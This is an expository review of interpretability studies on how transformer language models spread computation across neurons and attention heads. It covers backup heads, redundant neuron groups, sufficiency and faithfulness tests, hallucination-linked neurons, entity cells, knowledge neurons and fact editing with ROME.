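In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for such backups by measuring each component twice. Their main example is a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads contribute heavily to predicting this name. Removing them lowered the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight heads already known as backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing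 all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate knockouts added together.

The method has four steps:

1. Knock out each candidate alone in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Knock out the first set, here the three main heads, and treat the result as the new starting point.
3. Knock out each candidate again, on top of the first set.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

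Removing Spare, the backup neuron, from the intact four-neuron network changes nothing. Once Main is gone, removing Spare lowers the logit of "Paris" from 4 to 1, so its effect grows by 3. Removing Minor lowers the logit by 1 in either case, and removing Trigger lowers it by 4, so neither effect grows.

For GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues report how often each method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

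| Method | Backup ranked higher |
|---|---|
| single knockouts in the intact model | 60.3% |
| best gradient score in the intact model (GradDrop) | 66.5% |
| knockouts only after removing the main heads | 75.8% |
| growth between the two knockouts | 94.1% |

Knockouts after removal do worse than growth because they also pick out heads that mattered from the start. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always identify backups. A fully dormant backup can have the same activation, slope and knockout effect as an irrelevant component, so no formula that uses only those numbers can separate them.

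To check whether any damage of this size would activate the same heads, the researchers instead removed each of 16 other sets of three heads that caused similar damage at similar depths. The method then ranked the known backups higher only 40% of the time. The researchers also held the normalisation fixed, and the success rate rose to 98.3%, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

They then removed the three main heads while holding the eight highest-ranked candidates at their original outputs, so that these candidates could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. The candidates' response was therefore helping to keep "Mary" ahead.

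The method looks less precise outside this well-studied example. Growth correlated positively with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

All of these tests used attention heads. Running two knockouts for each feed-forward neuron in Llama-7B would take about ten hours per prompt, at 0.05 seconds per run. Gong and colleagues also compared gradient scores before and after removal, which worked almost as well on heads, at 93.8%. This comparison would take only a few passes for neurons. One could score all neurons, zero the ten highest-ranked, and score the rest again. Zeroing ten is better here than zeroing 300, because the answer still keeps over 40% of its average probability with ten removed, possibly due to backups.

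### Six neurons that can replace one another

The six neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" in Llama-3.1-8B show how far single knockouts can mislead. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passes their tests. They knocked out the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers as the group, as in the earlier sufficiency test, and tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six.

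They measured the damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as tokens that were likely become unlikely. Each member is in a different layer, so the layer number identifies it.

| Members removed | Divergence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
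| layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| all except layer 14 | 0.68 |
| all six | 4.56 |

Removing one member adds at most about 0.01 to the divergence, so the six single knockouts add up to about 0.06. Removing all six together adds 4.50, or 75 times as much. Removing the layer 14 neuron adds 0.01 when the other five are present and 3.88 when they are all gone. Removing the layer 12 neuron adds similarly little on its own, but it adds 1.55 once the neurons in layers 5 and 14 are gone. No member is essential. Even without the layer 14 neuron, the neurons in layers 5 and 12 are enough to keep the divergence at around 0.2.

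Removing a neuron can have little effect when several neurons support the same prediction, which Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting. This can happen without self-repair. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the logit of a word that begins with a vowel, and without them a word that begins with a consonant would lead by 4. With all six active, the vowel word leads by 8 and has a probability of 99.97%. Removing one neuron reduces the lead to 6 and the probability to 99.8%, a divergence of less than 0.002. Removing all six puts the vowel word 4 behind, with a probability of 1.8% and a divergence of 4.0. Removing one neuron has little effect even though the other five don't change their outputs, because the six together give the vowel word more support than it needs.

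In this example, the accuracy of the prediction depends on the choice of score. A direct logit score gives each neuron 2, which correctly predicts a logit drop of 12 when all six are removed. Activation times the gradient of the log probability gives each neuron only 0.0007, because a small change in activation barely affects the log probability when the answer is almost certain. These six scores add up to 0.004, but knocking out all six neurons together lowers the log probability by 4.0, about a thousand times more than predicted and the reverse of what Oskin found.

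The 64 combinations don't show whether the real group has spare support, as in this example, or whether its later members respond when earlier ones are missing. Comparing the remaining members' activations before and after a removal would help distinguish the two. A group that copies words from earlier in the text is less redundant. Removing just one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

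Joint knockouts reveal redundant neurons, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing all 44,850 pairs in a set of 300 neurons would take about 37 minutes per prompt in Llama-7B, and testing the nearly 4.5 million triples would take about 62 hours. Removing one neuron and then retesting the others takes only 299 more runs. In the vowel group, removing the layer 14 neuron first would show that the layer 5 neuron matters, because removing it as well raises the divergence from about 0.07 to 0.65.

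## Keeping only the top neurons, and whether another set would do

A knockout identifies the neurons a model needs, which may be only a small part of what it uses to produce an answer. In the four-neuron network from the background section, for example, Trigger is necessary but adds nothing to either logit. Similarly, nobody would expect the three critical units that Qin and colleagues found to be enough for the model to name the capital of France.

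The 300 neurons that Yu and Ananiadou disabled are probably not enough to produce an answer on their own either. When they disabled 1,000 query neurons in shallow layers, the answer also lost about 95% of its probability. They chose the 300 by how much each adds directly to the prediction, so that set presumably includes few of the 1,000. If every other neuron were set to zero, most of the 300 would have little to activate them.

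A test for sufficiency does the reverse: researchers keep the set, knock out everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues call a set of neurons that they test this way a circuit. Their two scores, the keeping and removal tests from the background section, compare averages over many prompts. Let *m* be the average of whatever measures the behaviour, such as the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. For a circuit *C*:

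faithfulness = (m(only C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all but C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

"All" is the intact model and "none" is the model with every unit under test knocked out, so an ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This kind of completeness is unrelated to whether scores add up to the output.

Suppose the average logit difference between "are" and "is" after plural subjects is 4.5 in the intact model and 0.5 with all the units knocked out. It is 4.1 when only the circuit runs and 0.9 when only the circuit is knocked out. Faithfulness is then (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.90, and completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.10. Without subtracting the 0.5 baseline, the removal test would give 0.9 / 4.5 = 0.20, and more than half of that would come from the baseline.

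A faithfulness of 1 doesn't guarantee that the circuit works on every prompt. If the circuit alone gave 8.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the average would be 4.5 and the faithfulness would be 1, even though the circuit did no better on the second prompt than keeping no neurons. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because knocking out the rest of the model removes neurons that counted against the answer. Since the full set of neurons always scores a perfect 1 and 0, the scores mean little unless the circuit's size is also given.

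### What each test leaves running

Three studies from 2026 report small sufficient sets, but they knock out very different parts of the model.

| | Arora and colleagues | Oskin | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | about 200 neurons per task | typically 8 components per prediction | a group of up to 128 neurons |
| Knocked out | all other feed-forward neurons, at every position | all other feed-forward neurons and attention channels, at the last position | the other feed-forward neurons in some of the group's layers, at the last position |
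| Replaced with | averages | zeros | zeros |
| Left running | attention | everything at earlier positions | attention, all other layers, everything at earlier positions, and a few neurons that are important on most text |
| What must survive | the preference for one verb form over another | the top token | nearly the whole distribution over next tokens |

Each of these tests keeps some of the rest of the model in place, so a set is "sufficient" only together with whatever is in the fourth row.

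### About 200 neurons for a verb

About 200 neurons chosen by RelP reached an average faithfulness close to 1 and an average completeness close to 0 on the four sets of singular and plural sentences that Arora and colleagues used.

Replacing the other neurons' activations with averages makes the task easier. The sentences in a task all share a template, so a neuron's average activation at a given position preserves what the sentences have in common, including signs that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. Attention also keeps running, and it can carry some information about the subject to the last position without any neurons. The baseline includes that contribution, so the formulas subtract it.

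Even a list of 200 neurons can leave a complicated mechanism to explain, because there may be many connections between them. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them instead of the neurons themselves. With their best method, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

In their better-known example, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed the score threshold. They picked 23 neurons whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, instead of keeping all 257 and knocking out the rest. They sorted the 23 into six clusters, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", saying a capital and saying "Austin", and multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every cluster except "state" could change the model's top prediction.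 Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

One neuron in layer 23 had an especially large effect. Changing its activation alone turned the top prediction from the capital into the name of the state on most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the neuron influences the step from state to capital, but it doesn't show that the 257 neurons, let alone the 23, could answer the question on their own. Both sets also lack the twelve always-active neurons that the researchers had removed by hand.

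### Eight components at one position

Oskin tested single predictions and searched for the smallest set that could produce each one. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the shortest list of top-ranked components whose removal changes the prediction.
2. Keep only these components at the last position and run the model. If it no longer produces the original token, find the component that falls furthest short of its usual contribution, and add the components that normally activate it. Repeat until the token comes back.
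3. Drop components that the set can do without, until removing any further one would lose the token.

In the small model that Oskin trained, the search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, keeping a median of 8 of the 46,080 components. The search excluded 12% of the predictions because the last token's vector produced them even with every component set to zero. Keeping the eight components with the highest direct contributions preserved only 7% of the 115 predictions, and keeping eight random components preserved none.

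The 7% result is a reason for caution about ranking components by direct contribution. The top components add most to the answer in the intact model, but they depend on other components to activate them, and a keep-only test removes those. A sufficient set needs both kinds, like Trigger and Main in the four-neuron network. Keeping more components doesn't solve the problem by itself. Where the search failed, it had accumulated an average of 489 components, and the model still did not produce the token.

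Oskin also tested whether each set simply pushes the model toward a fixed token, by keeping only that set at a position in a different text where the model would normally predict something else. The model produced the original token only 7% of the time. In 89% of cases it produced neither the original token nor the one expected in the new text. The sets evidently depend on information from their original context.

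Much of that information is computed at earlier positions, where all the components run normally, and the attention channels in the set can bring in the results. In one example, seven of the 18 components kept were attention channels. For "The capital of France is", the model might do much of the recall of "Paris" at the position of "France", using thousands of neurons, and the test at "is" would not count any of them.

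The search gave even smaller sets in some larger models:

| Model | Predictions solved | Median size of set | Predictions preserved by equally many top-ranked components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 131 of 150 | 6 | 1% |
| OPT, 125 million | 141 of 150 | 16 | 7% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 102 of 150 | 4 | 8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 47 of 60 | 2 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32 of 60 | 2 | 22% |

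The medians for the largest models exclude many predictions, almost half of them for Qwen2.5, and those may be the ones that need larger sets. The criterion is also lenient because the original token only has to rank first, even if its probability has dropped from 90% to 5%. Zeroing all the other neurons makes this easier by removing most of the support for other tokens.

#### Zeros flatter the kept set

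The replacement value matters much more when researchers keep only the top components than when they remove a few of them. Oskin kept the components that the direct scores had identified and replaced all the others. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, 5% when they were averages and 3% when they were values from other inputs.

Setting the other components to zero works best because most of their contributions cancel out, and zeroing them removes a large negative contribution to the answer's logit. That logit can even end up higher than in the intact model. Replacing the components' values with averages or values from other inputs leaves some of that negative contribution in place.

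To check whether small sets work only when everything around them is zero, Oskin repeated the search with each layer's missing output filled in by the linear transformation described in the section on totals, which accounts for much of what a layer normally adds. The median set had 18 components, compared with 16 when the missing output was zero. Small sets therefore don't depend on the rest being zero, although the repeated search left out the quarter of predictions that the transformation could produce without any components.

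These tests push a model so far from its normal state that keeping a larger set can preserve fewer predictions than keeping a smaller one. When Oskin kept four successively larger sets in Llama-3.2-1B, each containing the previous one, the share of predictions preserved was 12%, 12%, 0% and 38%. An added component can hurt if the components that normally offset it are missing. Failing a keep-only test is therefore weak evidence that a set is unimportant.

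### Groups that recur across prompts

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that do the same thing on many prompts. They scored neurons on ten million prompts by the absolute value of activation times gradient and recorded the top five in each of the first 30 layers. They then linked pairs of neurons that ranked high together far more often than expected from their individual frequencies. A clustering algorithm divided the linked neurons into groups, and the researchers kept those with at most 128 neurons.

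Three tests at the last position check whether a group of neurons explains a new prompt. Each measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new next-token distributions.

- Zeroing the group must change the distribution substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing all the feed-forward neurons in the same layers must do so too. Otherwise any group would look sufficient in layers that don't matter for the prompt.
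- Zeroing all of those neurons except the group must change little (a divergence of at most 0.2).

The last two tests spare the neurons in those layers that rank in the top five on more than 20% of all prompts. The whole model has 17 such neurons.

The group that favours words beginning with a vowel after "an" passes clearly. The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose without checking whether the group passed on them. Keeping its six neurons gave a median divergence of 0.053 and changed the probability of the top token by an average of 8 percentage points. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99 and an average change of 42 points. Removing nearly all the feed-forward neurons in the six layers gave a median divergence of only 3.15, so the other neurons in those layers apparently push toward unsuitable words when the six are removed.

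Across all kinds of text, at least one group of neurons passed the three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. This fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. When groups were limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts still had at least one layer explained.

Some of these passes are due to chance, because a prompt counts as explained if any of thousands of groups passes, and each group can pass in any combination of its layers. In the earlier comparison of scores, shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts, so roughly seven percentage points reflect something about how the neurons work together.

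For about nine prompts in ten, the method found no such group. The researchers point out that the scoring or the clustering may have missed a small group, so this doesn't show that the computation on those prompts involves many neurons. The successes also provide little evidence about how the model handles facts. When a language model sorted the groups by function, those for common phrases covered 31.3% of the explained prompts, and those for retrieval and computation covered only 2.9%.

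### Would another set do?

Finding a sufficient set doesn't show that the intact model relies on it. There are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose eight components from 46,080, and Oskin's search is given the token it has to recover. Random sets fail, so suitable ones are rare, but several could still exist. A stricter control would run the same search for the token that the model ranked second. If it succeeded about as often, with sets of about the same size, then finding eight components that produce the top-ranked token would not explain why the model ranked it first.

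Oskin tested whether the result depends on where the search begins by starting from random components instead of the top-ranked ones. The search succeeded almost as often, on 85% of predictions compared with 89%, and the median set was the same size. But the two searches often returned different sets, with an overlap of 0.31 on the Jaccard index (the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either). For instance, two sets of six that share three components have an index of 3/9, or 0.33.

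An overlap of 0.31 is far above the 0.0004 expected for random sets of the same sizes, so some components are clearly more important than others. About half the pairs of sets shared at least half their members, but a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. For those predictions, the model contains at least two separate sets that can produce the token at that position, so neither is the only mechanism.

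The removal test gives some protection against this mistake. If a set of neurons outside the circuit could produce the same behaviour, the behaviour should survive the circuit's removal, and completeness would be high. Completeness is near zero for the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, so a completely separate set that works equally well is unlikely. Other circuits could still share some of the 200, and a smaller part of the 200 might be enough, just as two of the six neurons in the "an" group can nearly replace the whole group.

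### Neurons that predict hallucination

The question of whether another set would do also arises when researchers select neurons with a trained classifier. The set then has to be sufficient for the classifier to predict something about the model, not for the model to produce an answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *H-Neurons* to look for neurons associated with hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer.

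Researchers had six models answer trivia questions several times and collected correct and false answers. For each neuron, they measured the size of its output relative to the whole layer's output while the model was producing the answer. They then trained a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted measurements to predict whether an answer is false. An L1 penalty on the size of the weights made most of them exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

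The H-neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. On trivia questions, classifiers that used them were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers also did better on biomedical questions. They usually did better on questions about things that don't exist, but for Llama-3.1-8B they were right 43% of the time, compared with 51% for random neurons. Amplifying the H-neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions.

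The results for random neurons suggest that the signal is not confined to a few particular neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B, at most a few dozen neurons chosen at random from more than two million were enough for 68% accuracy on trivia questions.

The L1 penalty makes the choice of neurons somewhat arbitrary when their activity is correlated. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. It can put 2 on one neuron and 0 on the other, or 1 on each. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, so it is 2 either way, and chance details of the data determine which neuron appears in the results. An L2 penalty adds up the squares, which gives 4 for the uneven split and 2 for the even one, so it spreads the weight across both neurons.

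Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the claim in September 2026 with two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models, one of them specialised in medicine. They propose five checks for any small set of neurons chosen in this way:

1. Correlate each selected neuron with every neuron outside the set. If more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with some outsider, the selection may be arbitrary.
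2. Draw at least five new training sets at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, and select neurons from each. An average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 means that the selection depends heavily on the particular examples.
3. Train the classifier again with an L2 penalty and take the same number of neurons with the largest weights. An overlap below 50% is a sign that the method is picking representatives from correlated clusters.
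4. Suppress the selected neurons, and compare the effect with that of suppressing equally many random neurons from the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models. An overlap close to zero points to neurons that are specific to one dataset or model.

The results of the first three checks for the general-purpose model, Gemma 3 4B, were:

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an outsider | Overlap after resampling | Also selected with L2 |
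|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Altogether, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close counterpart that the classifier could have used instead. Close counterparts may be common throughout the model, so this figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for random neurons. But the selection also changed under resampling, and the neurons selected under the two penalties barely overlapped. Both results suggest that another set of neurons would do.

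On trivia questions, the classifier still gave a false answer a higher score than a correct one 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 97% for biomedical questions and 63% for web questions. Cavus and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which made the task cleaner.

The suppression check is less convincing than their summary suggests. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant fall. But zeroing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, which is more than half of that fall. The significance test compared zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model intact, not with zeroing random neurons. Removing "hallucination neurons" may have made the answers worse because this study also kept neurons with negative weights, which are more active when the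 answer is correct.

On the fifth check, the trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, where chance would give practically none. The trivia and web sets shared one, and the biomedical and web sets shared none. There may be a small common core, but no neuron appeared in all three sets.

### When one neuron stands in for many

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether a single attention neuron could replace a whole set. They gave five models a short record with a website's name and its IP address and asked for one of the two. They found between one and nine heads per model that mattered for this task, then knocked out each neuron in those heads and picked the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the correct answer.

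They then trained classifiers to recognise prompts that ask for information from such a record. Classifiers that used the whole heads were at least 99.5% accurate in every model. The best single neuron separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly in one model. In another, it ranked a retrieval prompt above a prompt of the other kind only 66.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The whole heads in that model did so every time.

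Part of the discrepancy is that the neuron ranked first by knockout may not be the best one for a classifier. When the researchers ranked neurons by how much their activations indicate about the type of prompt, the top neuron was the same as in the knockout ranking in only one of the five models. The choice of unit probably matters too, because the architecture does not favour storing a signal in a single attention neuron.

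The single neurons also generalised poorly. Kadir and colleagues tested the same classifiers on records from another source without retraining them. The classifiers that used whole heads still ranked a retrieval prompt above a non-retrieval prompt at least 97% of the time. In three of the five models, the single-neuron classifier ranked them correctly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

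## Judging whether the computation is localised or distributed

People use small sets of top-ranked neurons to support at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, if a model stops giving an answer when researchers knock out a few hundred neurons, that result alone does not show that the model stores the fact in those neurons.

- **Few neurons write the answer.** Their direct contributions must make up most of a stated total, whether net, positive or absolute. Scores from the intact model are enough to test this.
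- **The model needs only these few neurons for the answer.** Removing them together must destroy the answer, while removing well-matched controls does not. Unrelated answers must survive.
- **These neurons store the fact.** They must supply the connection between France and Paris, and not just pass it on or signal that a city comes next. They should do this however the question is worded, and activating them should bring the answer back when the prompt doesn't name France.
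- **Changing these neurons changes the fact cleanly.** After an edit, the model must give the new answer to reworded questions and use it in related ones, while its other facts stay the same.

A set of neurons can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In the four-neuron network from the background section, Main and Minor write the whole answer but are not needed for it. Trigger is needed, although it writes none of the answer itself. If Trigger also activated the neurons that name France's currency, it would represent France rather than the fact about its capital.

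Yu and Ananiadou's knockout of 300 neurons is mainly evidence about whether the model needs those neurons to recall a fact. It doesn't test whether the neurons store the fact, or whether editing them would change it without side effects.

### Knowledge neurons and entity cells

The knowledge-neuron thesis is the claim that feed-forward neurons store facts. On this view, a feed-forward layer is like a memory in which each neuron's input vector is a key and its output vector is the value stored under that key. Dai and colleagues supported the thesis with experiments that suppressed and amplified neurons in BERT.

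Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that represent a person or place instead of a single fact about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience, which proposes that single brain cells can represent complex concepts such as one's grandmother. They searched for an entity's cell as follows:

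1. Run prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and record every feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token of the name.
2. Convert each activation to the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts.
3. Square the neuron's average over the entity's prompts and divide by its standard deviation over them. Take the neuron with the highest result.

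A neuron that averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 18, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 4 scores 9. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers for 99% of 200 popular entities.

Yona and colleagues suppressed neurons by multiplying their activations by factors as low as −3. At −3, suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama lowered recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, on a scale calibrated with unfamiliar names, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppression caused a substantial loss of recall for that entity without destabilising the model.

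Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is a much stronger intervention than an ordinary knockout, which sets it to zero. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a signal that the text is about Obama. Zeroing one of them lowers the signal from 10 to 9, while multiplying its activation by −3 lowers the signal to 6. A large loss at −3 therefore shows that changing the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall would fail without it.

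The second test was whether activating the neuron could replace the name. In questions like "Who is the spouse of X?", the researchers set the vector at X to an average over many entities and then activated one neuron. They counted the model as correct if the first token of a right answer was among its five most probable tokens. With the real name in the prompt, the model got 109 of 262 questions right. On those 109, activating the matching neuron gave a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for activating another entity's neuron.

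The second control shows that strongly activating an arbitrary entity's neuron isn't enough. A single neuron was sufficient for 41 of 79 entities, and activating several raised the count only to 42. However, the researchers tried strengths of up to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from the average and reported the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge could make the results optimistic. The results also don't show how much the neuron does at its normal activation.

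The effect is much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed an activation test based on the answer's probability, with up to five neurons activated.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
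| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 38% of the entities passed both tests, compared with 2.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo-7B had the second-best result, but suppression also affected the control entity, so that result is less specific than it looks.

Some of the neurons may represent a word more than an entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" have the same top neuron, as do "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at that word. But some neurons respond to more than spelling. The top neuron for "Paris" was also the top neuron for the city's name in other scripts, and the FBI's acronym and full name shared a top neuron.

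Even a perfect entity cell would give access to facts about an entity rather than store any particular one. If one neuron restores Obama's spouse, birthplace and party, it acts much like Trigger in the four-neuron network, and other neurons and attention heads still have to supply the answers. To change only the name of Obama's spouse, Yona and colleagues trained a vector to add to the model's internal state instead of adjusting the Obama neuron. The training penalised changes to six other facts.

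### The same method finds neurons for grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. BERT had to choose between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" in sentences like "Carl cures those horses". The method picked out the same neuron in layer 9 for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. It picked out another neuron, in layer 10, for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". The layer 9 neuron never appeared for singular combinations, nor the layer 10 neuron for plural ones.

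Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is correct before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often before plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

The neurons for grammar were about as concentrated as those for facts and lay in the same upper layers, so a small set isn't a sign that the method has found stored facts in particular. The comparison included a measure that doesn't depend on Dai and colleagues' thresholds. It is 1 if all prompts give the neurons the same relative scores, and 0 if the prompts' patterns of scores are unrelated.

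Suppressing the neurons also rarely changed which word BERT preferred. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on one set of sentences and by less on the others. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired new answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

These results are stronger evidence against the neurons being necessary or cleanly editable than against localisation in general. A single neuron that shifts the balance between singular and plural words is a fairly localised influence, even if the model usually gets the grammar right without it. The suppression results also don't rule out storage in several places, since removing one copy would leave the others.

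Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, an editing method that changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer. The edited model nearly always gave the new answer to the original prompt, but the change often didn't extend to related or reworded prompts. After they edited GPT-2 XL to output Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it gave a lawyer as the person to see about a toothache, but still gave a dentist for "tooth pain".

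Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that feed-forward layers store patterns of words, not knowledge. The synonym test supports them, since anyone who knows what "toothache" means should treat "tooth pain" the same way. The reversal test is less convincing. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that models retrieve facts in one direction, so a mechanism that retrieves the capital from "Canada" doesn't help retrieve "Canada" from the capital. A fact could therefore be stored in a few neurons and still fail the reversal test.

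### Editing works where tracing finds no fact

One might expect an edit to work best in the layers where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered correctly:

1. Add random noise to the vectors of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 92.3% to 0.1%.
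2. Restore the original feed-forward outputs at one position in five neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. This method is called causal tracing.
3. In a fresh copy of the model, use ROME to insert a false answer at one layer, and measure how much the probability of that answer rises.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to change there, as we would expect them to be if location determined where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and it was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

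ROME's average success at layer 6 was 99%, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion was the same when Hase and colleagues measured success on reworded prompts or the effect on similar subjects, and when they used another model or other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening facts, and an editing task designed to resemble causal tracing. Across all these versions, the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

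Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to. Because information accumulates in the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what other layers add. They argue that where the model carries a fact is a separate question from where one can best change it, not that causal tracing finds the wrong place. By the same reasoning, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the edited weights stored the original fact.

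Niu and colleagues agree with the results but object to the broader conclusion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change it. They blame the restriction to feed-forward weights and expect better results from studying attention and feed-forward layers together. That is plausible, but neither study tests it. The ROME experiments in both studies also examine whole layers or groups of layers, so they don't show whether a precise ranking of neurons would predict where editing works.

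Making a model stop giving a fact doesn't prove the fact is gone either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Knocking out neurons could likewise cut off the model's access to a fact that remains in its weights.

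### Answers made of partial contributions

For some facts, there may be no single component that provides the answer. Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They divided each attention head's direct contribution according to the words it drew on, and found four mechanisms that together favour "Italy":

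- **Subject heads** draw on "Colosseum" and promote things related to it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do so whatever the question is. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, for example, one of them still promotes "basketball".
- **Relation heads** draw on "country" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- **Mixed heads** draw on both parts of the prompt.
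- **Feed-forward layers** at the last position also promote many countries, again without favouring the right one.

Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 and the others have 2. Without the relation heads, "Italy" ties with "Rome", and without the subject heads it ties with "Spain". The model needs both groups to put "Italy" ahead of the other two, but the relation heads contain no information about the Colosseum.

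A ranking by log-probability increase can be hard to interpret because a neuron that raises the logits of all countries gets a high score for "Italy" as long as countries aren't already likely predictions. Such a neuron may be essential to the answer without storing anything about Italy.

Yu and Ananiadou's results only partly fit this account. If the same general country neurons produced every answer, they should have ranked high on most country prompts, but few of the top neurons in Llama-7B did. The difference may come from the models or from the method. Chughtai and colleagues added up the outputs of all feed-forward layers, and such a sum can hide neurons that promote individual countries.

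A computation can add partial contributions without using many components. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a network that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network always subtracts 1.5. The result is positive only if both conditions hold. The computation is divided between two detectors, but each could be a single neuron.

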